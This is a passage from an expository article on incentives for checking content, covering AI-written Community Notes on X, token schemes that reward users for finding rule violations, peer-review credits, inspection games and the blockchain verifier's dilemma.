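To separate the two causes, Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that had passed all of X's main tests, including the one for lopsided support, except the final score. In 33.7% of them, the existing ratings were good enough, but the notes stayed hidden because X's software discounts a high score that rests on few ratings. X would have displayed these notes if they had received more ratings of the same quality.

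Most of these notes were unlikely to get more ratings. Among those old enough for rating to have finished, 44.3% received no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day, and 68.8% received none after the third.

The R Street Institute's data on AI-written notes give a similar fraction by a different method. The institute classed 7,040 of 22,499 undecided AI notes, or 31%, as short of ratings. A filter for polarised ratings had stopped the rest, and the institute thought more ratings could not help them. This is hard to reconcile with its summary, which attributes the backlog mainly to a shortage of ratings.

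The two figures cover different sets of notes, so they should not be averaged. Miller and colleagues' 54% is a looser count because it includes every undecided note with fewer than ten ratings, whether or not those ratings were good. Still, a scheme that only got people to rate more would leave a large part of the backlog undecided.

Some notes lack enough ratings for reasons other than free riding. A note under a post that only fifty people have seen may never get ratings from ten people, and correcting that post would do little good. The vaccine study is better evidence of neglect because it compares posts with similar numbers of likes and reposts.

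The two causes also overlap. Wack and colleagues suggest that raters may skip a note when they expect the other political camp to reject it. A careful check seems pointless if the note will never appear. The note then gets few ratings and looks neglected, although the real obstacle is the disagreement raters expected.

### AI writers and the queue for ratings

An AI program can search the web, compare sources and draft a note in a minute or two. In the vaccine study, the automated fact-checker took an average of 66 seconds for the easiest third of posts and 77 seconds for the hardest third. A person's checking time would vary far more between an obvious hoax and a misread medical study.

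The R Street Institute's count covers almost all of the first seven months of AI-written notes. AI programs wrote 93 notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. Over the period counted, they wrote 7.4% of all notes but 13.9% of those X displayed. X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes.

The change was much larger by June 2026, when the program that Miller and colleagues run for X wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes. The number of notes that went on display each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

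If ratings had been the only limit, more notes could have produced so many more displays only if the new notes were better or used raters' time more efficiently. To some extent, AI notes are better and more efficient. The R Street Institute counted 304 ratings for each AI note displayed and 908 for each human one. Miller and colleagues' program used only 22% of all ratings in June 2026. Part of the saving in ratings comes from a second program, which tracks ratings as they arrive and can withdraw a note that is doing badly after only three.

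These comparisons don't match notes on the same posts, and people often write about heated subjects on which hundreds of contributors want a say. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compares AI and human notes on the same posts. The AI notes had a median of 22 ratings against 51 for the human ones, partly because they arrived later, yet people across the political spectrum rated them more favourably. So the AI notes' advantage does not come only from picking easier posts.

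AI writers also create work for raters. The most common complaint about AI notes, ticked in about half of unfavourable ratings, was that the post didn't need a note. Some programs fact-checked jokes. The R Street Institute counts 277,282 complaints that a note wasn't needed, which at a minute and a half each come to about 6,900 hours of volunteers' time.

The institute projects that 6,193 more AI notes would be displayed if raters finished rating the 7,040 that have too few ratings. It calls this estimate conservative, but the estimate assumes that 88% of the 7,040 would be displayed, which is about the rate among AI notes that reached a final verdict. That rate leaves out the notes that the polarisation filter stopped. If those count as failures, only about 26% of the AI notes with enough ratings were displayed, and at that rate about 1,800 of the 7,040 would be.

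Ratings were already scarce before X admitted any AI program to write notes, as the notes on the earlier vaccine posts show. The 86% rise suggests that written notes were scarce too. AI has largely removed that second shortage, but people are still needed to rate the notes.

### What people do when software checks for them

In the volunteer's dilemma, a user who knows that another user reads every post has no reason to read any. A program that examines thousands of posts a day should have the same effect on people who write notes.

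People were still writing between 60,000 and 70,000 notes in each full month of the R Street Institute's data, and March 2026 was on course for more. They may have cut back somewhat since then. In September 2025 people had written almost all the notes on display. A year later the total on display had grown by 86%. People had written at most 48% of the notes on display in June 2026, and if that share still held in September, the number of human notes on display had fallen by a tenth or more over the year. This is a rough estimate that combines figures from different months, and the number could also have fallen because faster AI notes were displayed instead, without people writing fewer notes.

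Miller and colleagues found that 42% of posts with a displayed note had no human proposal. They take this to mean that contributors saw the AI note, liked it and decided not to write another. This free riding is harmless, since a second note would have added little. Another 30% of posts with a displayed note had no AI proposal, so people still write notes on posts that the programs miss.

Readers can also check a post without writing or rating a note, by replying to it and asking X's chatbot Grok whether it is true. The reader wants an answer for personal use, but X counts the question as a sign that the post may be misleading, so asking can help moderation with no extra effort. One such sign can be enough to put a post in the largest feed that AI writers draw on, which held about 24,000 posts a day in June 2026. Counts of notes cannot show whether people who ask Grok also rate fewer notes.

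When a person spends half an hour on a note, at least one human has examined the claim before anyone rates it, but when a program writes the note, the raters may be the first people to do so. They can tap "helpful" without opening the links, and AI notes encourage this, since all of those in the R Street Institute's data cited a source and raters found them less opinionated than human notes.

Another article in the Columbia Journalism Review reports that many AI notes were inaccurate or missed important context, and that quality depended heavily on the developer. Two of the 24 AI writers that the R Street Institute studied did worse than the average person. But raters rejected many of their notes, so at least some people were reading them.

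Automated note writing may not reach the hard-to-check claims that raters neglect. Before drafting a note, Miller and colleagues' program predicts whether the post is likely to end up with a displayed one, and in the largest feed it drops about 83% of posts because of this prediction. It learned from past posts, including those whose notes failed because too few people rated them. If raters have been avoiding believable claims that take work to check, the program will have learned to drop posts with such claims too.

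## Paying checkers in tokens that buy the right to post

The token scheme of Alechina and colleagues relies on the fact that even users who leave the checking to others usually want to post. A post costs one token, and users earn tokens by finding violations in other people's posts. The idea comes from earlier work on file sharing. The fullest account of the scheme is in the journal version by Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018), *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*.

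### Free riding in file sharing

In a peer-to-peer network, users copy songs and other files directly from one another's computers. Each copy uses the supplier's bandwidth, and suppliers in the early 2000s also risked a lawsuit. Adar and Huberman (2000), in *Free riding on Gnutella*, sampled messages on the Gnutella network for 24 hours. Almost 70% of its users shared no files, and the top 1% of sharing computers returned nearly half of all responses. A follow-up, *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005), found that the network's overall performance was getting worse.

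Kazaa, another network, tried to discourage free riding by rating users on how much they uploaded compared with how much they downloaded. It gave newcomers an average rating to avoid penalising them. Friedman, Halpern and Kash (2006), in *Efficiency and Nash Equilibria in a Scrip System for P2P Networks*, describe how users got around this by downloading freely until their rating fell, then deleting their stored information and coming back as new users.

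Friedman and colleagues instead proposed scrip, a currency with no value outside the system. The person who wants a file pays one token to the person who supplies it. Newcomers start with no tokens, so a user gains nothing by rejoining under another name.

### How many tokens to issue

A scrip system can fail simply because it has the wrong number of tokens. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012), in *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, illustrate this with the Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op, a group of Washington parents who looked after one another's children in exchange for coupons, each worth half an hour of babysitting. At one point many couples wanted to save coupons for later, so they stayed at home and looked for babysitting work. But a couple could earn coupons only when another couple went out, so hardly anyone earned any.

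The co-op eventually issued more coupons, and couples began going out again, but then it issued too many. Most couples had enough coupons for the foreseeable future and saw no reason to spend an evening babysitting, so those who wanted to go out could not find a sitter.

Users save tokens so that they don't run out before they can earn more. The first token saved is valuable because the user may need it tomorrow. A tenth token would be spent much later, and people give less weight to a distant benefit than to effort today. It therefore makes sense to follow a threshold strategy, which means working while holding fewer than some number *k* of tokens and stopping at *k*. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012) prove in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems* that a large network of patient users has an equilibrium in which everyone follows a threshold strategy.

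The best threshold falls as the average number of tokens per user rises. Fewer people are then looking for work, so a user who needs a token can earn one quickly and has less reason to keep a stock. Beyond a critical average, the only equilibrium is one in which nobody works. Kash and colleagues call this a monetary crash, and adding more tokens after it happens does not help.

Up to that point, extra tokens improve the system because fewer users run out. The system therefore works best when it is close to collapse, and Kash and colleagues advise designers to stay somewhat below the critical average. Designers can also change the price. Charging two tokens instead of one has the same effect as halving what everyone holds.

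### What happens to one post

Alechina and colleagues apply this to a forum where each post again breaks the rules with probability *b*, without its author knowing. A check always finds a violation if there is one, and the checker can prove it to everyone at once. Posting is worth 1 to the author whether or not the post breaks the rules, and a check costs the checker *α*, between 0 and 1. This *α* is the *c* of earlier sections, measured in units of a post's value to its author.

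Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a user at random to submit a post. A user with no tokens cannot submit one.
2. The author gives one token to another user, whom the system picks at random from those below the maximum holding.
3. The author asks for volunteers. Everyone with fewer than *k* tokens volunteers, and the system picks one of them at random.
4. The volunteer checks the post. If it follows the rules, it goes up and the checker receives nothing.
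5. If it breaks the rules, the system discards it. A user whom the system picks at random from those with at least 1/*b* tokens then pays the checker 1/*b* tokens.

If one post in five is a violation, *b* is 0.2 and a checker earns five tokens for each violation found. Four checks in five earn nothing, so a check earns one token on average, which is the price of a post.

Because the system picks a single volunteer, two users never check the same post and nobody waits for somebody else to act. Paying only for violations found also deals with hidden effort. Alechina and colleagues note that the scheme can allow for checks that sometimes miss a violation. The reward for finding one would then have to be higher to keep the average payment at one token.

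### Why users pay one another

The number of tokens users hold would depend on luck if authors paid the site and the site paid the checkers, though that arrangement would seem simpler. The site would take in one token for every post, but its payments would vary with the number of violations. After a run of posts with few violations, users would have too few tokens to post, and after a run with many, they would have so many that nobody would volunteer to check.

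The error grows with time. Suppose 1,000 users hold 2,000 tokens in total, and *b* is 0.2. Over a million posts, the expected number of violations is 200,000, with a standard deviation of 400. At five tokens per violation, a typical deviation is 2,000 tokens, as many as the community owns. If users instead pay one another, the total number of tokens stays the same.

Alechina and colleagues argue that it is fair to take five tokens from a bystander for someone else's mistake because violations are accidental and equally likely for everyone, so each user pays the same on average as if the offenders paid. Charging the post's author would also require every user to have six tokens before posting, one for the post and five in case it broke the rules.

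The payment rule is hard to apply when violations are rare. If one post in a hundred is a violation, finding one earns 100 tokens, which someone must hand over. With an average of two tokens per user, almost nobody would have that many. The site would have to issue far more tokens or collect each reward from many users at once. Issuing more works only if users keep volunteering to check posts while they hold dozens of tokens.

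Newcomers start with no tokens, for the same reason as in file sharing. They must therefore find a violation or wait for an author's token to arrive by chance. If *b* is 0.2, about one newcomer in nine would find no violations in ten checks.

New members also lower the average holding because they join with no tokens. When the average drifts too far, the system multiplies everyone's tokens by the same factor.

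### Theorem 1

Alechina and colleagues prove that for any ε > 0, if the community is large enough and its users are patient enough, there is a threshold *k* such that it is an ε-Nash equilibrium for users to volunteer as checkers whenever they hold fewer than *k* tokens. In this equilibrium, volunteers check every post, so no violation gets through.

The first half of the proof shows that each user in a large community can predict how many others will volunteer, because the share of users with no tokens, one token, two tokens and so on stays close to a single pattern. As tokens pass between users at random, every possible way of distributing them becomes equally likely in the long run, but most of these ways give nearly the same shares. For example, if 1,000 users have only two tokens between them, there are 1,000 ways for one user to hold both and 499,500 ways for two users to hold one each.

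If other users raise their thresholds, more people compete for each check and tokens are harder to earn, so a user benefits from keeping a bigger stock. A user's best threshold therefore never falls when the others raise theirs. Alechina and colleagues use this to show that, when users are patient, some threshold is each user's best choice if everyone else uses it.

The theorem does not rule out the equilibrium in which every user has a threshold of zero and nobody checks anything. Alechina and colleagues suggest that the site publish the better threshold and ask users to follow it. Once enough of them do, nobody gains by using a different one. The site can also threaten to shut down if nobody checks.

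The paper describes everyone as able to post in the equilibrium without checks. But under its payoff formula, a user without a token cannot post and could gain by becoming the only checker. With *b* at 0.2 and *α* at 0.05, finding a violation takes five checks on average, which cost 0.25 and earn five tokens, each worth a post. A site that strictly enforced the fee would therefore probably not get stuck with no checks. The risk is greater on a site that lets people post without paying.

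This argument depends on some users having run out of tokens, which won't happen if the supply is too large. A site is sure to have a volunteer unless every user other than the author holds at least *k* tokens. With 1,000 users and *k* equal to 5, they can all hold that many only if the supply is at least 4,996 tokens, an average of just under five each. But the site cannot treat *k* as fixed, because users lower their thresholds as tokens become more plentiful. In file sharing, users notice a crash at once because nobody will send them a file. On a forum, posts would keep appearing unchecked, so a crash could go unnoticed for some time.

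### When checking every post is worth it

Let *C* be the harm that one published violation does to the site, for example through a fine or a lawsuit. Without checks, a post is worth 1 to its author and causes harm *C* with probability *b*, so the average gain per post is 1 − *bC*. With checks, the author gets the 1 only if the post follows the rules, which has probability 1 − *b*, and the check costs *α*. The average gain is then 1 − *b* − *α*. Checking is better when

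1 − *b* − *α* > 1 − *bC*,

which simplifies to

*C* > (*b* + *α*)/*b*.

With *b* at 0.2 and *α* at 0.05, *C* must exceed 1.25 to justify checking every post. That is the 1 the author loses when the system discards the post, plus 0.25 for the five checks it takes on average to find one violation. If only one post in a hundred is a violation, each violation has to be worse, with *C* above 6.

Alechina and colleagues treat the site as a separate party that suffers the harm. On a site that its members run, the members suffer it instead, and the same condition shows whether checking makes them better off as a group. The calculation assumes that every author has a token and that someone always volunteers.

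### The simulations

The theorem applies to communities that are "sufficiently large", so Alechina and colleagues ran simulations to find out how large that is. They gave users an average of two tokens, set *k* to 5 and *b* to 0.2, and started the system close to the predicted distribution of tokens. Over one million rounds, they recorded the Euclidean distance between the actual and predicted distributions.

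With 1,000 or more users, the distance stayed below 0.005, about the same as if a third of 1% of users moved from one holding to another. With 100 users it could be ten times as large, which Alechina and colleagues think may still be tolerable.

They also started from the most extreme distribution possible, in which every user had either no tokens or nine. The system settled into the predicted distribution after about five rounds per user, so the starting point hardly matters.

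Taking five tokens from one person seems harsh, so Alechina and colleagues tried taking one token from each of five people. They expected this to make no difference, but the distribution of tokens among users shifted by a distance of 0.152, equivalent to moving about 11% of users to a different holding. The new distribution was just as stable and the system reached it slightly faster, but more users had no tokens. They could not calculate this distribution in advance because the method in their theorem does not cover shared payments.

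The program made simulated users volunteer to check content when they held fewer than five tokens. The simulations therefore test whether tokens circulate as predicted, but don't show whether real people would choose to check.

### How much a checker gains

Alechina and colleagues do not discuss two weaknesses that follow from the predicted pattern. With the values in the simulations, their method implies that about 31% of users have no token at any given moment, so nearly a third of attempts to post fail. If those lost posts count against the scheme, *C* must exceed about 2.4, instead of 1.25, for it to beat having no checks. More tokens would reduce the loss but bring the site closer to a crash.

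The other weakness is that authors' tokens go to users at random, including those who never check anything. In the same conditions, a user who never volunteered to check would have no token about 40% of the time, compared with 31% for a user who followed the rules. Over 100 chances to post, the user who followed the rules would do about 69 checks and be able to post about nine more times than the free rider.

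Checking would still be worthwhile at *α* = 0.05, because nine extra submissions, about seven of which follow the rules, are worth about 7 units, while the effort of 69 checks amounts to about 3.5. If each check took much more than 0.1 units of effort, a user would do better never to volunteer. Most of what a checker earns goes to other checkers, because only users with at least five tokens can be made to pay for a find, and checkers reach that level more often.

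This shows that a check can earn one token on average and still bring the checker much less than one extra post. It does not contradict the theorem, since the values in the simulations were arbitrary and a site could choose others.

Handing out authors' tokens at random also rewards people who open several accounts. Someone with ten accounts would receive about ten times as many tokens without checking anything. Starting newcomers with no tokens stops people from rejoining to collect free ones, but it does not stop them from collecting authors' tokens through spare accounts.

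### Users who never post

Tokens in these models are valuable only because they buy the right to post. Alechina and colleagues assume that every user always has something to post, so if the system picks a user who submits nothing, they treat that user as having left and remove them from the list. The scheme therefore gives people who only read no reason to check posts, though Alechina and colleagues do not say so. On a site where most visitors only read, the few who write would have to do all the checking.

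How much each person checks would also depend on how much they want to post. Someone who comments once a month needs one token a month, which one check earns on average. A pharmacist who reads a medical forum every day but seldom writes would be an excellent checker, but the scheme gives them almost no incentive to check.

A few readers might collect tokens anyway. In *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (2007), an early version of the work on crashes, "hoarders" are users who never request anything and keep what they earn. They take tokens out of circulation, which makes it harder for everyone else to pay, but they can also prevent a crash by absorbing a surplus.

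People who work for nothing have the opposite effect in file sharing, because others can then get files without paying. Friedman and colleagues estimated that if more than 1,145 people always helped, nobody else would have a reason to, however large the network was. They assumed that each user could supply 1% of the files requested, that the burden of supplying a file was a tenth of the benefit of receiving it, and that users were very patient and made one request a day.

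That figure does not apply to the posting scheme, where a token buys the right to post, not a check. Even if a dutiful member checked every post, the others would still need tokens, and they would have fewer chances to earn them because the dutiful member would be competing for every check.

### Bilibili's review credits

Chinese websites had already tried rewarding users in an internal currency for reporting bad comments. The video site Bilibili, the social network Weibo, and Tencent, which runs Qzone, gave credits to users whose reports an administrator confirmed. Users could spend the credits only on the site, for example to unlock features or to make up for breaking a rule. Ji (2016) argues in *On Credit-based Incentive Mechanisms of Voluntary User Comment Reviewing in Social Networks* that such schemes fail in the long run.

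In Ji's model, a user who reads a comment pays a small cost for reading it. With probability *p* the comment is malicious, and the user then also pays the cost of having seen something unpleasant and the cost of writing a report. A valid report earns *r* credits, each worth *u*. Reading and reporting is worthwhile only if

*p* × *r* × *u* > cost of reading + *p* × (cost of unpleasantness + cost of reporting).

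If reading costs 0.1 and the other two costs are 0.5 each, a report has to earn more than 3 units when one comment in twenty is malicious, and more than 11 when one in a hundred is. The required reward rises as malicious comments become rarer, as does the reward for finds in the volunteer's dilemma.

Ji expects the reward to shrink instead. Each report adds credits to the total, and new users often receive some on joining, so each credit loses value. Sites also capped the credits a user could hold, so users at the cap earned nothing for another report. Ji concludes that in either case rational users eventually stop reading comments and leave them to the people who spoil them.

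The token scheme avoids this inflation because the number of tokens is fixed. Its users also stop volunteering, when they reach a threshold of *k* tokens, but they keep spending tokens on posts, so they fall below *k* and volunteer again. A Bilibili user who had reached the credit limit and had nothing to buy had no such reason to return. The fixed supply is therefore of little use unless people keep wanting what the tokens buy.

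Ji's analysis is a short theoretical note with no data on what users did. Ji reports that Tencent had closed its scheme years earlier and that Bilibili's had achieved far less than expected, but for Bilibili cites only a page on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. The model assumes that readers get no enjoyment from comments, so nobody in it would read any without credits. Real users read comments anyway, so the only extra effort in reporting one is writing the report. Ji's condition therefore probably overstates how large the reward must be, although the point about credits losing value still holds.

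### Points for reviewing scientific papers

Scientists face the same problem when they review one another's papers. Reviewing takes hours, the whole field benefits, and anyone can submit papers without reviewing any. The journal publisher PeerJ (2022) announced tokens that reviewers can use to reduce the fee for publishing their own papers. Other proposals would require such tokens to submit a paper.

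Francia, Gallinucci and Golfarelli (2026), in *From Volunteerism to Duty*, propose that authors spend one token for each review a journal requires, usually two or three, and earn one for each review they write. In their simulation, about 136,000 groups of authors reviewed voluntarily for three years and then used tokens for three years. With tokens, the queue of papers waiting for reviewers shrank sharply, editors sent half as many invitations, and authors received decisions sooner.

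Some of this improvement comes from the assumptions. A simulated author who needed tokens always accepted an invitation and took ten days on average to write the review, whereas a volunteer accepted one invitation in five and took 81 days. The simulation assumes that tokens make people that willing and that fast, and does not test whether they would. Francia and colleagues also gave every group three tokens at the start so that submissions did not stop while people earned their first ones.

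They expect shortages more than crashes. Tokens leave circulation when researchers retire without spending them or when volunteers review more than they submit, and late or poor reviews earn only part of a token. They propose that journals monitor the supply and issue more tokens when it runs low. This makes the journals the kind of central bank that Alechina and colleagues avoided. It is less risky here because a journal pays for every completed review, whether or not the reviewer finds something wrong.

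Paying for every review brings back the problem of hidden effort, because a careless review looks much like a careful one until somebody reads it closely. Francia and colleagues leave that close reading to the editors, who can withhold part of a token. They surveyed 100 editors of computer science journals, and 30 replied. The most common worry, which 45% raised, was that people reviewing only for tokens would do it badly.

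Zhong (2026), in *Want Better ML Reviews?*, thinks compulsion is part of the problem. Many conferences in machine learning already require authors to review, and Zhong argues that this produces rushed reviews by people who lack the time or the expertise. Zhong proposes "OpenReview Points", named after the website that many of these conferences use, with prices meant only as illustrations:

| Earning points | Spending points |
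|---|---|
| Standard review: 1 | Decline a reviewing duty: 5 |
| Emergency review: 2 | Excuse a co-author from reviewing: 10 |
| Award for an outstanding review: 3 more | Ask for an extra expert reviewer: 50 |
| Taking on the job of extra expert reviewer: 50 | Free conference registration: 100 |

Submitting a paper could also require a deposit of 10 points, which the author would get back if the paper was accepted or at least a fair attempt. The range of rewards partly addresses the objection about people who never post, because a researcher with no paper to submit this year can still use points for a free registration or save them for a later submission. Similarly, a forum could let tokens buy something that readers want, as well as the right to post.

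Zhong would forbid people to give away or sell points, because otherwise researchers with money could buy points instead of doing the work. Francia and colleagues would let a senior researcher spend tokens on a newcomer's submission, though they recognise that in a severe shortage authors might add a co-author just for their tokens. Zhong suggests giving newcomers a starting balance and a period of lighter penalties. A starting balance is safer here than on a forum, because a scientist's publication record makes it much harder to come back under a new name.

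Every review would create new points, and the refundable submission fee would take few of them out of circulation. Zhong accepts that points could lose value as the total grows, as Ji expected of credits, and suggests expiry dates and temporary discounts to encourage people to spend them. Neither Zhong nor Francia and colleagues have tried their scheme on real reviewers. Zhong argues that nobody can rerun a conference under different rules, and recommends that the first conferences to adopt points use them only to allocate existing benefits, such as free registration, so they can compare the results with earlier years.

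## Random checks and planted violations against deliberate rule-breaking

The token scheme works when people break the rules by accident, for example by posting a photograph without knowing it is copyrighted. Spammers and scammers break the rules on purpose and adjust to what the checkers do. Alechina and colleagues therefore analyse a second version of their forum, in which each author decides whether to break the rules. A harmless post is still worth 1 to its author. A violation that stays up is worth κ (kappa), which is greater than 1, and a violation that a checker catches is worth nothing. Checkers still earn tokens only by finding violations.

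### Why checkers cannot catch everything

Theorem 2 of Alechina and colleagues states that this game has no equilibrium in which checkers catch every violation. The proof assumes that there is one and derives a contradiction:

1. If checkers catch every violation, an author gets 0 for a violation and 1 for a harmless post, so nobody posts violations.
2. If nobody posts violations, a check takes effort and never earns a token, so nobody checks.
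3. If nobody checks, an author gets κ for a violation and only 1 for a harmless post, so authors post violations, which contradicts step 1.

A bigger reward doesn't help, because a checker who never finds anything never receives it.

Game theorists study similar conflicts as *inspection games*, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other whether to inspect. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to work on arms control in the 1960s. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses the simpler example of ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. In equilibrium, the share of passengers whom the inspectors check equals the fare divided by the fine, and the share who travel without a ticket equals the cost of one inspection divided by the fine.

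Suppose the fare is €3, the fine €60 and the cost of an inspection €1.50. Inspectors then check 5% of passengers, and 2.5% of passengers don't pay. A fare dodger pays €3 in fines on average, the same as the fare, and an inspection brings in €1.50 on average, the same as its cost. If the cost of an inspection doubles, inspectors still check 5% of passengers, but the share who don't pay rises to 5%.

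Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that ticket inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and avoided them.

Munich fines fare dodgers, so it can deter most of them while checking few passengers. A forum whose users can return under another name can punish a violation only by discarding the post, so it has to check much more often.

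### The random-check rule

Alechina and colleagues propose checking each post with probability 1 − 1/κ, where κ is the value of a violation that stays up and a harmless post is worth 1. A violation then stays up with probability 1/κ, so on average it is worth the same as a harmless post. The site decides at random whether to check a post only after the author has submitted it, because authors who knew that no check was coming would break the rules.

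Authors now have no reason to prefer acceptable posts to violations or the reverse, so any share of violations is possible. But checkers need violations to find. Let *β* be the share of submitted posts that are violations, and let *β\** be the share the site will tolerate. The site pays 1/*β\** tokens for each find, so a check earns one token on average if *β* equals *β\**. As Alechina and colleagues admit, this perversely means that the site wants its users to break the rules at the rate *β\**.

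To keep *β* there, the site announces that it will follow the observed share of violations and check each post with probability

1 − *β\**/(*βκ*).

For example, if a violation is worth twice as much as a harmless post (*κ* = 2) and the site tolerates one violation per hundred posts (*β\** = 0.01), it checks half of all posts and pays 100 tokens for each violation found.

| Observed share of violations (*β*) | Share of posts checked | Average value of a violation to its author |
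|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 2 |
| 0.75% | 33% | 1.33 |
| 1% | 50% | 1 |
| 2% | 75% | 0.5 |
| 5% | 90% | 0.2 |

When violations double, the site checks 75% of posts and a violation is worth only half as much as a harmless post, so authors post fewer of them. When violations halve, the site stops checking and violations become worthwhile again.

By Theorem 3, these rules produce an ε-Nash equilibrium in a large enough community of patient users, who again volunteer while they hold fewer than a fixed number of tokens. In the example, violations make up 1% of submissions, and half of them get through. The site can make violations as rare as it likes by choosing a smaller *β\**, but the reward for finding one rises in proportion. Tolerating one violation per thousand submissions requires a reward of 1,000 tokens.

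### Estimating how many posts are violations

The site can observe only the violations that checkers find, so to estimate the violation rate it must divide these by the number of checks, not the number of posts. If 1% of posts are violations and the site checks half of all posts, the violations found equal only 0.5% of all posts. Using 0.5% in the formula would end all checking, even though the true rate was exactly at the 1% target.

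Alechina and colleagues suggest checking at the fixed rate for about 1,000 posts, then adjusting only if *β* is more than about two standard deviations from *β\**. In the example, 1,000 posts lead to 500 checks, which find about five violations, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Finding ten, twice the expected number, is just enough to trigger an adjustment. Detecting a halving takes about 1,600 checks, or 3,200 posts.

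A more serious problem is that checking may never restart. If the observed share falls to half the target, the site in the example stops checking and so detects no further violations. The recorded share then stays the same however many violations authors post. A minimum checking rate of a few per cent would prevent this, but the published rule does not include one.

The model also gives *κ* the same value for everyone. A spammer for whom an advertisement is worth ten harmless posts will keep posting advertisements until the site checks 90% of posts. If the site checks 50%, each attempt is worth five harmless posts to the spammer on average.

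### The harm from violations that get through

Alechina and colleagues also calculate when random checking is better than no checking. Let *C* again be the harm from one published violation and *α* the cost of a check. Without checks, every author posts a violation, so the average gain per post is *κ* − *C*. With checks, they put the gain at 1 − (1 − 1/*κ*)*α*, which is the author's average gain minus the average cost of checking. Checking is then better when

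*C* > *κ* − 1 + (1 − 1/*κ*)*α*.

This leaves out the harm from violations that nobody checks. A submitted post is a violation with probability *β\** and gets through with probability 1/*κ*, so the average harm per post is *Cβ\**/*κ*. Subtracting this from the gain with checks gives the corrected condition:

*C*(1 − *β\**/*κ*) > *κ* − 1 + (1 − 1/*κ*)*α*.

With *κ* = 2, *β\** = 0.01 and *α* = 0.05, the minimum value of *C* rises only from 1.025 to 1.03. The omission therefore hardly affects the decision whether to check, but it matters for choosing *β\**. If *C* is 100, violations that get through cause an average harm of 0.5 per post, twenty times the cost of the checks. A site in that position should tolerate far fewer violations, even though it must then pay a much larger reward for each find.

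### The verifier's dilemma in blockchains

Blockchains, shared records of transactions that many computers keep without a central authority, have the same problem. Computers called miners compete to add the next block of transactions and earn a reward. They are also supposed to check the blocks that others add, but this work is unpaid and slows them down. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this the *verifier's dilemma*. According to *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020), a miner who skips the checks risks building on an invalid block and losing the reward for the new one. This happened in July 2015, when some Bitcoin miners extended a chain that contained an invalid block.

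*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) proves a more general version of Theorem 2. No system of rewards and fines has an equilibrium in which everyone is certain to be honest if verdicts are yes or no, honest work always passes, and checking has a cost. Fining checkers who approve false work doesn't help, because checkers who skip the check are never fined when nobody cheats.

Even frequent cheating may not give checkers enough incentive to do every check. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) reports computer experiments on checking whether someone had really trained a machine-learning model. Checkers could still gain by skipping some required stages when a substantial share of the work was dishonest.

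*Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) studies the dilemma in optimistic rollups, which process transactions away from the main blockchain and post only a claim about the result. The claim stands unless a checker, called a validator, challenges it in time. Anyone who makes a false claim loses a deposit, which goes to the challenger.

In their example, a check costs $1, a successful false claim would let an attacker steal $1 billion, the deposit is $1 million, and a validator who misses a false claim loses $100,000. In equilibrium, about one claim in 1.1 million is false, and a single validator checks 99.9% of claims. If the deposit rises to $10 million, false claims become about nine times rarer, but the validator checks only 99% of claims. Undetected fraud becomes slightly more likely, although the reward for catching it is ten times larger.

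### Planting errors for checkers to find

Checkers need violations to find, but these can be planted. Mamageishvili and Felten show that a validator will always check if the share of false claims is greater than the cost of a check divided by the sum of the reward for finding a false claim and the penalty for missing one. Nobody would make false claims that often if a validator always caught them, so the system's designer would have to post them.

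Planted violations would also give checkers a reason to work when nobody breaks the rules, so the forum would no longer need real violations. Step 2 of the proof of Theorem 2 then no longer holds. If 1% of the posts that checkers see are plants, and each find earns 100 tokens, a check earns one token on average even if every user obeys the rules. With *κ* = 2, the site could then check 60% of posts, which would make a violation worth only 0.8 to its author.

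*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes the best-known design, TrueBit, a system for outsourcing computations. Someone posts a task, a solver does it for a fee, and other people can check the answer. In about one task in a thousand, the system forces the solver to submit a wrong answer, and whoever reports it wins a jackpot.

The difficulty is keeping these forced errors secret. The solver prepares a right and a wrong answer and commits to both before learning which one to submit. The choice depends on two random numbers, one held by the solver and one from the next block in the blockchain. Checkers see the solver's number only after the deadline for challenges. A solver who reveals it early loses the deposit, half of which goes to the person who reports the leak.

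Checkers earn money only from the rare errors, so a check that costs $1 requires a jackpot of at least $1,000. Teutsch and Reitwießner also make the jackpot proportional to the difficulty of the task, since otherwise people would check only easy tasks. Volunteers on X similarly neglect hard claims, but a site cannot readily measure how hard a post is to check before somebody checks it.

Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that TrueBit would need a tax of five to fifty times the cost of the computation to pay for checking, partly because people may dislike irregular rewards. They say only experiments can settle the right rate. A later proposal, *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018), replaces the jackpots with proof that each solver did the computation independently.

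### Testing whether validators are paying attention

Another method is to ask checkers a question that only someone who has done the work can answer. In Mamageishvili and Felten's version, a validator combines the result of the computation with a private key and must reply only if the resulting number falls below a threshold. Someone who skipped the computation doesn't know whether to reply and loses a deposit for getting it wrong. If a check costs $1 and the deposit is $1,000, requiring a reply to slightly more than one claim in a thousand is enough to make checking worthwhile.

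Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, designs a similar test in which the system picks a validator at random. Lee calculates that testing in fewer than 1% of rounds, with penalties under $1,000, can keep every validator attentive. This result is theoretical and assumes that validators have identical costs.

According to *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), validators of the two largest optimistic rollups, Base and Arbitrum, still typically earn nothing for checking correct claims. Anyone can become a validator on either system, so if they paid validators for checking, one operator could do the computation once and collect rewards under many names. Anchuri and colleagues estimate that if rewards did not fall as more names joined, Arbitrum's main network could sustain at most two independent operators under the default settings. Requiring a longer proof from each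 name would raise the maximum to 29, because extra names would cost more to run.

These tests rely on computations whose answers are hard to guess. A verdict on a post is usually yes or no, which is easy to guess, so a forum has to test its checkers with posts whose verdict it already knows.

### Test posts on Stack Overflow

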